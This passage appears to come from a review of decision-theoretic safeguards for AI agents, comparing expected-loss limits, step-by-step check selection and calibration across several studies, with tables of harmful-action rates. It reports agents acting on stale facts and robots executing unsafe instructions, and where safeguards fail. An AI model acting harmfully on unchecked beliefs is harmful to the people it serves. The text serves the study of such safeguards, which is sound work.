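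- the probability of a loss above 0.5 is at most 5 percent.

Otherwise it looks for a check worth making, and declines if there is none. The main test used simulated phone tasks in which most of the relevant stored facts had been made stale or hard to verify. The table covers 600 cases, each run three times.

| Method | Harmful actions | Average price of checks | Cases in which the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
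| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Run every affordable check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| Choose each check after the last result | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

Both methods with no harmful actions used the same probabilities and limits, so the last row shows the gain from deciding step by step. On development data, a version that looked only one check ahead carried out 17 percent of the safe actions, and allowing for a second check raised this to 100 percent. When an action depends on two doubtful facts, confirming either one alone may not change the decision, so each check looks worthless by itself. The same short-sightedness kept the Bayes-risk agent waiting in front of the two doors.

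The researchers transferred only the core of the method to a second environment. Compared with always acting, it reduced harmful actions from 19.0 to 7.9 percent, but it also reduced task success from 35.5 to 28 percent.

### Is a limit on expected loss enough?

Wang and colleagues never removed the 5 percent limit on its own, so their tests do not isolate its effect. If a single fact is wrong with probability 0.3 and the error would cause a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.3, which the first condition allows but the 5 percent limit forbids. If the loss would be 10 or more, the limit adds nothing, because the first condition already requires a probability of 5 percent or less. The limit therefore makes the agent stricter about moderate losses but not about disasters. It would not have stopped the agent in the earlier rare-disaster example, because the loss of 2,000 had a probability of 0.001,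 far below 5 percent.

The experiment that came closest to testing which condition mattered varied the loss threshold, which was 0.5 in the main run. When checks were penalized, thresholds of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 gave identical results with no harmful actions, while thresholds of 1 and 2 gave the same results as always acting. Because the threshold appears in both conditions, these results can't show which one mattered. The identical results from 0.1 to 0.5 suggest that the fixed 5 percent limit determined the outcome, but the same would happen if few actions had expected losses in that range.

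Derner separately tested an extra limit that forbade the robot to execute an instruction whenever the probability of "unsafe" exceeded a cap. With the cap, the average loss in cross-validation went from 0.251 to 0.252, and the robot executed no unsafe instruction with or without it. The cap made little difference because the loss of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction already rules out execution when the probability of "unsafe" is much above 5 percent.

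*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents' tool calls numerically, without a language model. Limiting the accumulated risk over a whole task raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful action from 7.0 to 11.8 percent, with the same amount of computing. Once the agent had reached the limit, it used its checks on harmless actions late in the task.

None of these results shows that an expected-loss limit needs a second condition alongside it, but none of the tests included rare, enormous losses, which are the main reason to want one. Wrong probabilities did far more damage. When Wang and colleagues fed the language model's raw confidence into their system, with both conditions applied, 65.8 percent of the cases ended in a harmful action, almost as many as with no safeguard.

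### Confidence and belief

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80 percent of the facts to which an agent gives an 80 percent chance should be true. In the memory study, the average gap between raw confidence and actual frequency was 0.319. Fitting the probabilities to training data reduced the gap to 0.082, and the harmful actions disappeared, but the system then allowed only a third of the actions instead of nearly all of them. With a tenth of the training data, 3.4 percent of the cases still ended in harm. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for medical diagnoses, where mistakes mattered ten times as much.

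Asking the model repeatedly and counting its answers did little to distinguish easy cases from hard ones in Derner's calibration data, because the ten answers were unanimous on 74 to 98 percent of the instructions, depending on the set-up. Unanimous answers were also more reliable in some settings than in others. One model, Gemma 4 without reasoning, unanimously called 199 household test instructions clear, and 38 of them were not. In the new robot settings, it unanimously called 42 instructions clear, and all of them were.

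In a version of the robot that used only the votes, a small change in one fitted parameter could determine whether it ever executed a clear instruction. This version turned ten votes for "clear" into a probability of (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), where ν is a small number fitted to the household data. Under the loss table, the robot executes after a unanimous vote only if ν is below 5/12 (about 0.417). For Gemma, the fitted value was 0.447, which gives a probability of 88.6 percent, so the robot never executed a clear instruction. The next lower value on the grid, 0.398, gives 89.7 percent and would have cut the average loss on the outside benchmark from 0.490 to 0.106. Adding the graded ratings removed this abrupt change and improved calibration, reducing the Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.189 to 0.165.

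Calibration alone does not give an agent a belief over models. It describes how often the agent is right across cases like those in the training data. A belief over models also specifies what else would be true if the agent were wrong, and how the agent should update after each answer. Unlike a stated confidence of 80 percent, the sampled boards in Battleship specify both, because every question has a definite answer on every board.

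Calibration also cannot supply a possibility that the agent never considered. The memory system has to identify which stored facts an action depends on before it can assess them. In a separate test with familiar tools, it identified every critical fact and caused no harm. With unfamiliar tools or data formats, or loosely worded requests, it missed 4 to 8 percent of the critical facts, and 8 to 15 percent of the cases ended in a harmful action.
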